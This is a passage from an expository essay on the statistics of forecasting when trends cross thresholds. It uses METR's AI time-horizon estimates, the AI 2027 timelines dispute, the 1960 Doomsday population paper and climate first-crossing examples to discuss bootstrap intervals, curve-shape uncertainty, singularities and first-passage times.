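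One remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive observations, long enough to keep the runs intact. The blocks can't be too long, because a 30-year record contains only six separate five-year blocks, which gives little variety to draw from. Another is to model the correlation, resample the unpredictable part of each error, and rebuild the series from the resampled parts.

Data can also be correlated within groups rather than over time. METR's test tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an AI system that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others. In its 2025 paper, METR therefore resampled families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. Each resample used the same tasks for every AI model, so when those tasks were unusually easy, the estimated horizons of all the models rose together and the slope of the trend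 changed much less. This is one reason the doubling time estimate is more robust than the horizon estimates.

### Resamples that never cross

Many programs handle non-crossing trends badly by default. If a resampled slope is −0.5 points a year, dividing 40 by it gives −80, which the program treats as a crossing 80 years ago and sorts before the earliest future dates. Some forecasters notice these impossible values and delete them. In the noisy case, keeping or deleting them lowers the upper limit from 500 years to about 60, although only 2.3% of the draws are affected.

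The error is worse when more trends fail to cross. Suppose the slope of 4 has a standard error of 4. About 16% of draws then never cross, so there is no year by which 90% have crossed. If the forecaster deletes the non-crossing draws, the 90th percentile becomes 33 years. That figure, like the experts' median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assumes the crossing happens, so the forecaster should report the 16% with it.

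Sorting "never" after the latest date works because a percentile depends only on how many results lie beyond it, so a late draw counts the same whether it crosses in 900 years, in 90,000 or not at all. A single "never" makes the mean infinite, and deleting those draws doesn't fix the problem. In the noisy case, about three draws in 10,000 have slopes between 0.01 and 0.02 points a year, and their dates are 2,000 to 4,000 years away. Slopes between 0.005 and 0.01 are half as common, but their dates are twice as far off, so they add just as much to the average. The same is true of each further halving, so the sum has no limit. A computer will still print a mean, but it depends mostly on the few flattest slopes drawn, and running more draws won't make it converge.

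Even with careful bookkeeping, the bootstrap can mislead when the true slope may be exactly zero. It centres its draws on the estimated slope, which will be above or below zero by chance. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, 84% of the draws cross the threshold, giving plausible-looking dates for an event that will never occur. With a true slope of zero, the share of draws that cross is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks but the estimate is, on average, still as many standard errors from zero as before.

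### METR's forecast of month-long tasks

The slope in METR's March 2025 forecast had none of these problems. METR asked when AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, which it set at 167 working hours. It chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start producing value, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. This puts the growth rate about ten standard errors above zero, far enough that dividing by it is stable.

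METR illustrated the calculation with o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Its horizon was 39 minutes, and 167 hours is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. METR used a doubling time of 218 days for this illustration, so eight doublings take 4.8 years and end in the autumn of 2029. A doubling time twice as long would make the date 4.8 years later, whereas halving o1's horizon would add one doubling and make it only 0.6 years later.

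For its full forecast, METR randomly perturbed its data 10,000 times for each source of noise, then refitted and extrapolated the trend each time. It resampled the tasks, the attempts at each task and the AI models. It also varied how it weighted the tasks and how strongly it smoothed the success curves, and it multiplied each task's length by a random factor to reflect how much people differ in the time they take. The choice of tasks and the variation between attempts contributed most of the spread in the forecasts.

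With all the sources combined, the central estimate was late 2029 and the 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031. The version that used only models from 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but METR had much less confidence in that version because it rested on six models. METR wrote that most of its uncertainty lay outside the calculation, in possible changes to the growth rate and in whether results on its test tasks would carry over to real work.

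### What happened to the forecast

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and more than doubling the number that take people eight hours or longer. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the same as METR's latest estimate with the old tasks. The estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Part of the change came from lower estimates for older models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

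The new estimate of the trend since 2023 was just inside the 95% interval of the old estimate. METR cautioned that this agreement is weaker than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks were the same. It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produced a slightly different trend.

Forecasters disagreed about whether the faster growth would continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of computing spending. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 ranged from about 15 hours at the 20th percentile to about 40 hours at the 80th.

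Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If o1's horizon had doubled every 218 days from December 2024, it would have reached only about six hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the new task set includes much longer tasks and most of its human completion times are estimates.

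We can now redo the one-month calculation. A working month of 167 hours is 4.2 times a working week of about 40 hours, or 2.06 doublings, which take 7.4 months at 3.6 months each. Counting from the date of the update, the horizon reaches one month in early July 2027, or slightly earlier if we count from the release of the models. The July date is more than two years before METR's central estimate and over a year before the start of its 80% interval.

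The new date isn't very sensitive to the estimate of November's horizon. A true horizon of 20 hours would delay the crossing by 3.6 months, and one of 80 hours would bring it forward by the same amount. Even if growth went back to one doubling every 212 days, the horizon would reach a month around the end of January 2028. For the crossing to fall in late 2028, when the interval begins, each doubling would have to take nearly a year. Growth could also speed up. In 2025, METR expected AI systems to begin automating a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have, and expected this to shorten the remaining wait.

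All these dates are for METR's test tasks. Faisal also reports the investor Ramez Naam's estimates of how long a real-world task models can complete 80% of the time. Naam based these on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times Naam's estimate for Google and 41 times the one for OpenAI. Closing a gap of that size would take a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current rate. The delay for real work would probably be longer, because Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

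### Why resampling missed the change

METR drew 10,000 resamples from results that already existed in March 2025, fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic scale, and extended the line until it reached a time horizon of one month. The slopes differed, but each line assumed a constant growth rate. The spread of dates therefore measured how precisely the data determined the past growth rate. It didn't account for a future change in that rate, because neither the existing results nor a straight line could include one.

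A confidence interval for the crossing date can miss badly when the slope changes. If the index has risen 4 points a year for decades and the slope doubles to 8 tomorrow, the trend will cross the threshold in 5 years, outside the interval of 6.3 to 20 years calculated for the steady case. A longer record would have narrowed that interval around 10 years and made the miss look even more surprising.

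METR's early work used models from 2023 and 2024, which gave a doubling time of about six months, while models from 2024 alone gave about three. METR judged that no extrapolation from so few points would be robust, so it built a set of very short tasks to extend the trend back to 2019. The longer record greatly reduced the sampling error, but it also gave more weight to years when growth was slower. The six-model fit that METR trusted least has so far done better. Relying on short records still isn't a good rule, because six points can easily suggest a speed-up that isn't there, and METR couldn't have used resampling in March 2025 to determine whether this one was real.

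Resampling also cannot detect an error that all the data share. METR calculates the length of a task from the times of people who complete it and leaves out those who fail. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in these human times widens the intervals for the horizons by 14%, but accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Resampling the successful attempts would not have revealed that shift. The shift has little effect on the date, since at 3.6 months per doubling it brings the crossing forward by one to two months.

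Forecasters can add possible changes of trend to the calculation, but they must take the size of those changes from another source, such as the history of similar trends. Suppose this history suggests that the index's slope typically shifts by 1 point a year from one period to the next. If we assume such a shift happens now and is independent of the sampling error, the standard error of the slope rises from 1 to √2, and Fieller's interval for the steady case widens from 6.3–20 years to 5.6–33 years.

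## When several curves fit the past equally well

All the intervals in the previous section assume that the forecaster has chosen the right shape of curve. Uncertainty about whether the trend is straight, accelerating or levelling off is separate from sampling error, and for distant thresholds it is often larger. The crossing lies outside the years the data cover, and curves that fit those years equally well can diverge quickly beyond them.

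### Three curves through the same record

Suppose an index stood at 20 ten years ago and stands at 60 today, and its threshold is 100. The gap is again 40 points and the average rise 4 points a year. Three curves pass through both readings, with *t* in years from now:

- a straight line, 60 + 4*t*
- a gently accelerating curve, 60 + 4*t* + 0.06*t*(*t* + 10)
- an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 90, which is 90 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 7^(−*t*/10)).

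| Years from now | Straight | Accelerating | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| −5 | 40 | 38.5 | 38.7 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 112 | 84 |
| Reaches 100 | in 10 years | in 7.9 years | never |

Over the ten years of data, the two bent curves stay within about 1.5 points of the straight line and within 1 point of each other. If yearly readings typically miss the trend by 2 points, a straight line fitted to eleven of them gives a 95% interval of 8.7 to 11.6 years for the crossing (by Fieller's method). Both bent curves cross the threshold outside that interval.

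To tell the accelerating curve from the straight one, the forecaster has to estimate the coefficient 0.06. With eleven readings its standard error is 0.068, so the forecaster can't distinguish it from zero. After seven more years of readings, the coefficient is three standard errors above zero. But an accelerating index crosses the threshold in 7.9 years, so this evidence arrives less than a year before the crossing.

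### Four trajectories for AI time horizons

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in METR's test results. The analysis borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who may have answered questions of different difficulty. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

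*θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people take, but it also includes a random amount, because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

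Ability follows a trend over release dates, with a random deviation for each system. The analysis used four shapes for this trend. In the linear version, the time horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic version accelerates. The power-law version can bend either way, but it bent upwards when fitted to the data. The saturating version is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

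The analysis estimated how well each shape would predict a result left out of the data, scoring it by the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities were almost identical, but the crossing dates were not. The table gives the mean crossing date for a 50% time horizon and, in brackets, the 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the probability given the data.

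| Trend in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For one-month tasks, the three curves that cross the threshold do so within ten months of each other. For 125-year tasks, a possible requirement for fully automated coding in the analysis, their crossing dates span two and a half years. The linear and quadratic intervals for that threshold overlap, but each excludes the other's mean date. A reader shown only one row would not see this disagreement.

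The one-month dates aren't comparable with METR's, because they fit the 4.3-month doubling time only if a month means about 720 hours, counted around the clock, rather than METR's 167 working hours. The longer month adds two doublings, or nine months. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, a 720-hour horizon would arrive around February 2028, just before the linear interval starts and well inside the two accelerating ones. This is only mild evidence for acceleration, because METR describes typical errors of a factor of two in either direction for each measured horizon, which would shift the date by 3.6 months.

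Thomas Kwa of METR replied to the analysis, pointing out that METR has data back to 2019. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the linear trend and a power law that accelerates only slightly. When the older systems were added, the curves' scores were even closer, within about 3 points, but no single smooth curve fit well because the early systems put a kink in the trend.

The other replies concerned the tenfold gap between two definitions of 80% success. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis got much shorter ones. He suspected that the reanalysis made tasks look too variable because it treated guessed completion times like measured ones. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. His objection weakens the tenfold figure but doesn't help in choosing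 between the four shapes.

### Looking for a ceiling

Only the saturating curve removes the date altogether. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems. METR had reported that such a curve would not start to slow until far in the future. The new fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

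The two results differ partly because the fits minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old system and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but METR didn't choose its curve to minimise that error.

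A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling. The fitted curve inflected in June 2025, when horizons were around two hours or less, so its ceiling was about four hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the following February, which ruled out this particular S-curve.

Capability could still level off eventually. Ge and colleagues also proposed that capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and a later one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Growth then looks exponential as long as a new curve starts to rise before the last one flattens, and it stops when no new curve follows. They put the second inflection at June 2026. Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months that November, but one could always explain that by adding a third curve. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say that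 data alone cannot rule out either possibility.

Ceilings are hard to estimate before growth has clearly slowed. In the index example, two S-curves with ceilings of 90 and 120 can pass through the same two endpoints and stay within 2 points of each other for the whole ten years. The curve with the higher ceiling reaches 100 in exactly 10 years, while the other never reaches it.

### Growth that reaches infinity

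Some accelerating curves do something stranger than cross early. If a quantity *A* grows in proportion to its size, the growth is exponential. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to a power of its size:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* greater than 1.

Dividing both sides by *A*^*r* and integrating from today's size *A*₀ gives

1 ÷ *A*^(*r*−1) = 1 ÷ *A*₀^(*r*−1) − (*r* − 1)*kt*.

The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at a definite time. *A* is then infinite. If *g* is today's growth rate as a fraction of today's size, this happens after

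*t** = 1 ÷ ((*r* − 1) × *g*).

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With *r* = 2 and growth of 5% a year, the singularity is 20 years away. The quantity doubles in the first 10 years, again in the next 5, and again in the next 2.5. It reaches ten times its present size in year 18 and a thousand times in year 19.98, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the date.

The formula for the singularity date divides by *r* − 1, where *r* is the exponent, so a small change in *r* moves the date a lot when *r* is close to 1. At *r* = 1.1 the singularity is 200 years away, and at *r* = 1 there isn't one. If the estimate of *r* is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.1, the dates within one standard error range from 100 years away to never.

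*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate keeps rising but *A* is finite at every date. In general, there is a singularity only if the times the quantity needs for each small step upwards, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total.

Ord applies this to AI systems that build better AI systems. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If rounds take 2 years, then 1, then half a year and so on, infinitely many fit into 4 years. If every round must take at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit before any date, so there is no singularity however large each improvement is. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, though he adds that progress could still be dangerously fast.

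The test depends on the whole curve, but data cover only the part so far. Ord therefore concludes that, without strong assumptions about the curve's form, measurements can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after never becomes infinite if its growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, though those three months might look like the start of a singularity. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* ran into this problem when it tried a fifth curve, which had a finite-time singularity. It gave the singularity's date a prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data. Fitting the curve to the data barely changed the distribution, so any date read from it would have been the analyst's assumption.

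### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date came from three members of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with population *N*:

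d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*).

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The fitted *k* of 0.99 makes the exponent in the growth equation about 2.01, which is far enough from 1 for the date to be stable. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years. The .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, so the paper could name Friday the 13th.

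The paper was partly a joke (it predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will be squeezed to death rather than starve) and partly a case for birth control. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. The 1960 Science News headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*, omitted that condition.

The curve matched the population well for a long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly above the curve. The formula gives 5.6 billion for that year. For mid-2024 it gives 76 billion, but the actual population was 8.2 billion.

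The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. Under the equation, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994. Instead, population growth began to slow in the 1960s (Alexander 2019, *1960*). For another three decades, anyone checking only the total population would have thought the forecast was on track.

Von Foerster and colleagues also supported their date by calculating that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years from the data of his time, and Elizabeth I to within 110. That is evidence that the curve described the past, but it couldn't show that the mechanism would continue, and the margin of 5.5 years didn't allow for it stopping.

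### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* with a model forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons up to a required level. It gave 45% of its weight to a curve with a singularity, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

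If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months,

after which the horizon is infinite. This is the power law from above with *r* of about 1.15. The critique by titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the 45 months don't depend on the current horizon. A system that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The 10% matters far more, since 5% would give 90 months and 20% would give 22.5, yet the original model treated it as exactly known.

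titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost equally good. By 2030 one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the model's "exponential" option turned out to accelerate, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

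The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed that many curves fit the data. On the 15-nanosecond objection, it argued that doubling time depends on the level of capability, not the calendar date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a first doubling time of about 16 years. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it isn't evidence for the 10%.

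The group also corrected a bug. The speed-up of AI research was meant to grow gradually, but the code made it grow too fast, and running the model backwards implied that AI had once slowed research down. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. Combined with fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller improvements, the corrections moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

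The group now thinks it should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would stay at or above 80% however long the task. If such a system arrives at a finite date, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on this kind of task, not infinite intelligence, so the idea isn't absurd in itself.

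The argument implies that the curve bends upwards at some point before it reaches infinity, but its weakness is that it doesn't show when. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before the end. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is possible but considers it less likely. Its second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on one helps with the rest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated how much easier each doubling is than the last. Comparing hours with weeks implied 7%, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If "easier" means faster, the curve reaches infinity after 14 times the first doubling time at 7%, and after about 3 times at 30%.

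### Averaging over shapes

When no single curve is clearly right, a forecaster can weight each curve and average their probabilities of having crossed the threshold by each date. With equal weights on the three curves for the index, and ignoring sampling error, the chance of crossing is one third by year 8 and two thirds by year 10. It stays at two thirds after that because one curve never crosses. This average reflects the uncertainty about which curve is right, including the possibility of never crossing, better than any one curve's interval does.

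The combined forecast depends heavily on how much weight each curve gets. For 125-year tasks, an even split between the quadratic and power-law trends gives an average date of March 2030. Adding the linear trend with equal weight moves it to December 2030. If the saturating curve gets a quarter of the weight, there is almost a 25% chance of no crossing. Once that chance exceeds one half, the forecast has no median date.

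Ideally the data would set the weights. In Bayesian averaging, a forecaster gives each shape a prior weight and multiplies it by how well that shape predicted the data. If the data favour acceleration over a straight line by two to one, a forecaster who initially gave acceleration a 50% weight ends at 67%, and one who gave it 20% ends at 33%. If the data favour neither shape, both forecasters keep their original weights.

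Another method, stacking, weights the curves so that their combined forecast best predicts results left out of the fit. Korenblit, a data science student, used it on METR's results to compare a straight trend with one that bends in early 2024. The bent trend got 64% of the weight, although the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result a lean rather than a clear win. When two curves make nearly the same predictions about the past, many different weights score almost equally, so the best weights are poorly determined. The left-out results also come from within the existing record, so a curve can predict them well and still extrapolate badly.

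The remaining weight has to come from judgement about mechanisms and from the history of similar trends. Forecasters should therefore publish the date under each shape as well as the average, so that readers with other views can apply their own weights. They can also state in advance which observations would change the weights. For example, the three curves for the index predict 75.7, 80 and 84.5 in five years. Those values are at least 4 points apart, which is twice the typical error of a reading. Averaging still leaves out any shape that nobody considered. In 1960, a weighted average of exponential and faster-than-exponential curves would have missed the slowdown that began within the decade.

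## First crossings and random fluctuation

Most quantities fluctuate around their trend, so even a forecaster who knew the trend's future path exactly couldn't say for certain when the quantity would first reach a threshold. A single warm year can pass 1.5 °C well before the warming trend does. The first crossing usually comes before the trend's, and the gap depends on how the quantity fluctuates.

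The index that starts 40 points below its threshold and rises by exactly 4 points a year has its trend crossing in year 10. Suppose each yearly reading differs from the trend by an independent random amount with a standard deviation (typical size) of 10 points. In year 7 the trend is still 12 points below the threshold, but the reading has a 12% chance of reaching it. The chance that at least one reading has reached the threshold is 19% by year 7, 58% by year 9 and 79% by year 10.

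An index measured more often has more chances to cross a threshold early. Scientists call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when it has less than 1 million square kilometres of ice (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024). According to the review *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean*, the first ice-free day in September is expected about four years earlier, on average, than the first September whose monthly average is ice-free.

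Climate scientists can measure how far fluctuation moves a first crossing by running one model many times with the same emissions, so that the runs differ only in natural variability. In the runs reported in *Predictability of an ice-free Arctic using the CESM Large Ensemble*, the first ice-free September came between 2032 and 2053 with high emissions, and between 2043 and 2058 with moderate emissions. Jahn, Kay and colleagues (2016), in *How predictable is the timing of a summer ice-free Arctic?*, put the resulting uncertainty at two decades. They also found that knowing common measures of the average state of the ice, past or present, doesn't reduce it.

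### Fluctuations that accumulate

In the index example, a high reading one year has no effect on the next. In other quantities, shocks persist. A company that loses a tenth of its value starts the next day from the lower level. In the standard model, Brownian motion with drift, the quantity rises at a steady average rate, the drift μ, and also takes a tiny random step up or down at every moment. The steps are independent and add up, so after *t* years the quantity is typically σ√*t* from its expected level, where σ measures the size of the fluctuations. With a drift of 4 points a year and σ = 5, the index would rise by 40 points in ten years, give or take about 16.

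The time at which such a quantity first reaches a threshold *a* points above its starting level has a known distribution, which *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017) traces to a 1915 paper by Schrödinger. Its density is

*f*(*t*) = *a* ÷ (σ√(2π*t*³)) × exp(−(*a* − μ*t*)² ÷ (2σ²*t*)).

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian, or normal, distribution describes where the quantity is at a given time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it first reaches a given level. Its mean is *a*/μ and its variance is *a*σ²/μ³. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, describe its use in modelling how long industrial strikes last. The fluctuating quantity is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when that distance first reaches zero.

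For the index, with *a* = 40 and σ = 5, the distribution gives these waits in years:

| Drift, points a year | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 5.7 to 15.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 8.9 to 34 |

Halving the drift doubles the mean wait but nearly triples the standard deviation, because the variance has μ³ in its denominator. Even at the higher drift, the range is slightly wider than the 7.3 to 15 years in the first section, where the index didn't fluctuate and the forecaster was unsure only of the trend.

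The mean wait equals the time to the trend crossing, yet more than half of first crossings come earlier, because a few very late ones pull the mean up. *Exact calibration of structural models via time-change* (2026), which models a company's default as the moment its value first falls to a set level, gives the chance that no crossing has happened yet. Rearranged for a rising quantity, the chance of a crossing by year *t* is

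Φ((μ*t* − *a*) ÷ (σ√*t*)) + exp(2μ*a* ÷ σ²) × Φ(−(μ*t* + *a*) ÷ (σ√*t*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The part before the plus sign is the chance that the index is above the threshold in year *t*. The rest is the chance that it has already crossed but has since dropped back. With a drift of 4, these are 50% and 8% in year 10, so there is a 58% chance that the first crossing comes by the date of the trend crossing. With a drift of 2, the chance is 60%.

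### No drift, or drift the wrong way

If the drift is zero, the index is certain to cross eventually, but the mean wait is infinite. Redner (2022) derives both results in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, and also derives a typical time, by which half of all paths have crossed. For the index, this time is about 141 years. One path in ten still hasn't crossed after 4,000 years, and waits like these make the mean infinite. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) notes that any drift towards the threshold makes the mean and variance finite again.

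A second boundary also makes the mean crossing time finite. Redner describes an investor who buys a stock at $100, will sell at $200, and loses everything if the price reaches zero. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $1 each day, it is equally likely to reach $200 or zero first, and takes an average of 10,000 days to reach one of them.

When the drift is away from the threshold, the chance of ever crossing is

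exp(−2|μ|*a* ÷ σ²).

If the index falls by 1 point a year, the chance is exp(−3.2), or about 4%. If it falls by only 0.2 points a year, the chance is 53%. Lee and Whitmore use the formula for medical data in which some patients are cured and so never relapse or die from the disease.

Paths that cross the threshold against the drift have the same distribution of crossing dates as paths that drift toward it at the same rate. When the index falls by 1 point a year, the 4% of paths that reach the threshold take 40 years on average, just as they would if the index were rising by 1 point a year. A forecast that says "if it happens, it will take about 40 years" therefore fits both a certain event and a very unlikely one.

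### The average path and the average date

Forecasters often have many simulated paths from different models. They can average the paths and find when the average crosses the threshold, or find when each path crosses and average the dates. The two methods can give very different dates.

Differences in slope make the average crossing date later than the date when the average path crosses. Suppose two paths start 40 points below the threshold, one rising 2 points a year and the other 8. They cross in 20 and 5 years, an average of 12.5, but the average path rises 5 points a year and crosses in 8. *From Boundary Crossing of Non-Random Functions to Boundary Crossing of Stochastic Processes* (Brown, de la Peña and Sit, 2012) gives an extreme case in which each path is a straight line whose slope comes from an exponential distribution. The average path crosses after a finite time, but the nearly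 flat paths make the average wait infinite, as the flattest slopes did in the bootstrap.

Fluctuations around a trend have the opposite effect. Averaging many paths cancels their ups and downs, so the average path stays close to the trend and loses the early crossings. With the yearly readings at the start of this section, the average path crosses the threshold in year 10, but individual paths first cross it in year 9 on average.

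Victor de la Peña, a statistician at Columbia University, compared the methods on rainfall projections from 19 climate models. The work appears in Way and Naud's *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space* (2011). Rainfall crossed the threshold when it fell to one standard deviation below its average for the second half of the twentieth century.

| Region | Average of the models' dates | Date of the average path | Median of the models' dates | Running-extreme method |
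|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean | 2010 | 2035 | 2018 | 2008 |
| US Southwest | infinite | 2018 | 2011 | 2004 |

*How long will it take?* (De la Peña, 2011) explains that three of the models for the Southwest had not crossed the threshold by the end of the twenty-first century, when the simulations stopped. Counting their dates as infinite makes the average crossing date infinite, while leaving them out makes it late 2004. De la Peña objected that leaving them out throws away information and proposed the running-extreme method instead. For each model, this method records the largest shortfall in rainfall so far, which is finite even if the model never crosses. It then averages these shortfalls across the models and finds when the average reaches the threshold.

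The method always uses every path, but it doesn't recover the average date. De la Peña proves that the average wait is at least half the time the average running extreme takes to reach half the threshold. An upper limit requires extra conditions because the average wait can be infinite even when the average running extreme reaches the threshold on schedule, as in Brown and colleagues' straight-line example. For the Southwest, it is simpler to report the median crossing year, 2011, and that 16% of models had not crossed by 2100.

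De la Peña concluded that the average of the dates is a better forecast than the date of the average path because its expected squared error is smaller. This follows if the real climate is equally likely to behave like any of the 19 models and the aim is to predict its first crossing. Both conditions are open to doubt. *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) argues that the spread between climate models doesn't fully capture the uncertainty of a forecast. And someone planning reservoirs may care more about when the trend crosses, which the average path estimates more directly.

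He also argued that the earlier dates had proved more accurate, because both regions were already becoming drier by 2011. That is only weak support, because an early first crossing can be an ordinary dry spell rather than part of a trend toward a drier climate. Even when the climate isn't changing, normally distributed rainfall is more than one standard deviation below its average about 16% of the time.

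### What should count as a crossing

The right definition of a crossing depends on what happens at the threshold. A flood wall fails the first time water goes over it, so its owner needs to know the date of the first crossing. A farmer deciding whether to replace an orchard with a crop that needs less water should ignore one dry year and wait for a lasting change. A stricter definition gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to meet.

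The table shows the delay for the index with yearly readings, which rises 4 points a year and fluctuates by 10. For each definition, it lists the first year by which the index has at least a 50% chance of having met that definition.

| Definition of crossing | Year |
|---|---|
| One reading at or above the threshold | 9 |
| The trend itself at the threshold | 10 |
| Average of the last 5 readings at or above it | 12 |
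| Three readings in a row at or above it | 13 |
| Average of the last 20 readings at or above it | 20 |

After a single reading above the threshold, the next one has a 49% chance of being back below it. After three in a row, the chance is 7%, so a delay of about four years removes most false alarms. When fluctuations accumulate, the formula for drift away from a threshold gives the chance that an index later falls a given distance below it. For an index with σ = 5 that has just crossed, the chance of later falling at least 5 points below the threshold is 20% if the drift is 4 and 45% if the drift is 2.

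An average of the last *n* yearly readings estimates the trend's value at the middle of the period, so on a straight trend it lags by (*n* − 1)/2 years, which is 2 years for a 5-year average and 9.5 for a 20-year one. But if the fluctuations are independent, averaging 20 readings cuts their standard deviation from 10 points to 2.2. Forecasters can avoid the lag by fitting a line to the readings and using its end point, as the Copernicus tool does. The end of a 20-year line is about twice as uncertain as the average of the same readings, though, and it is also biased if the trend has bent.

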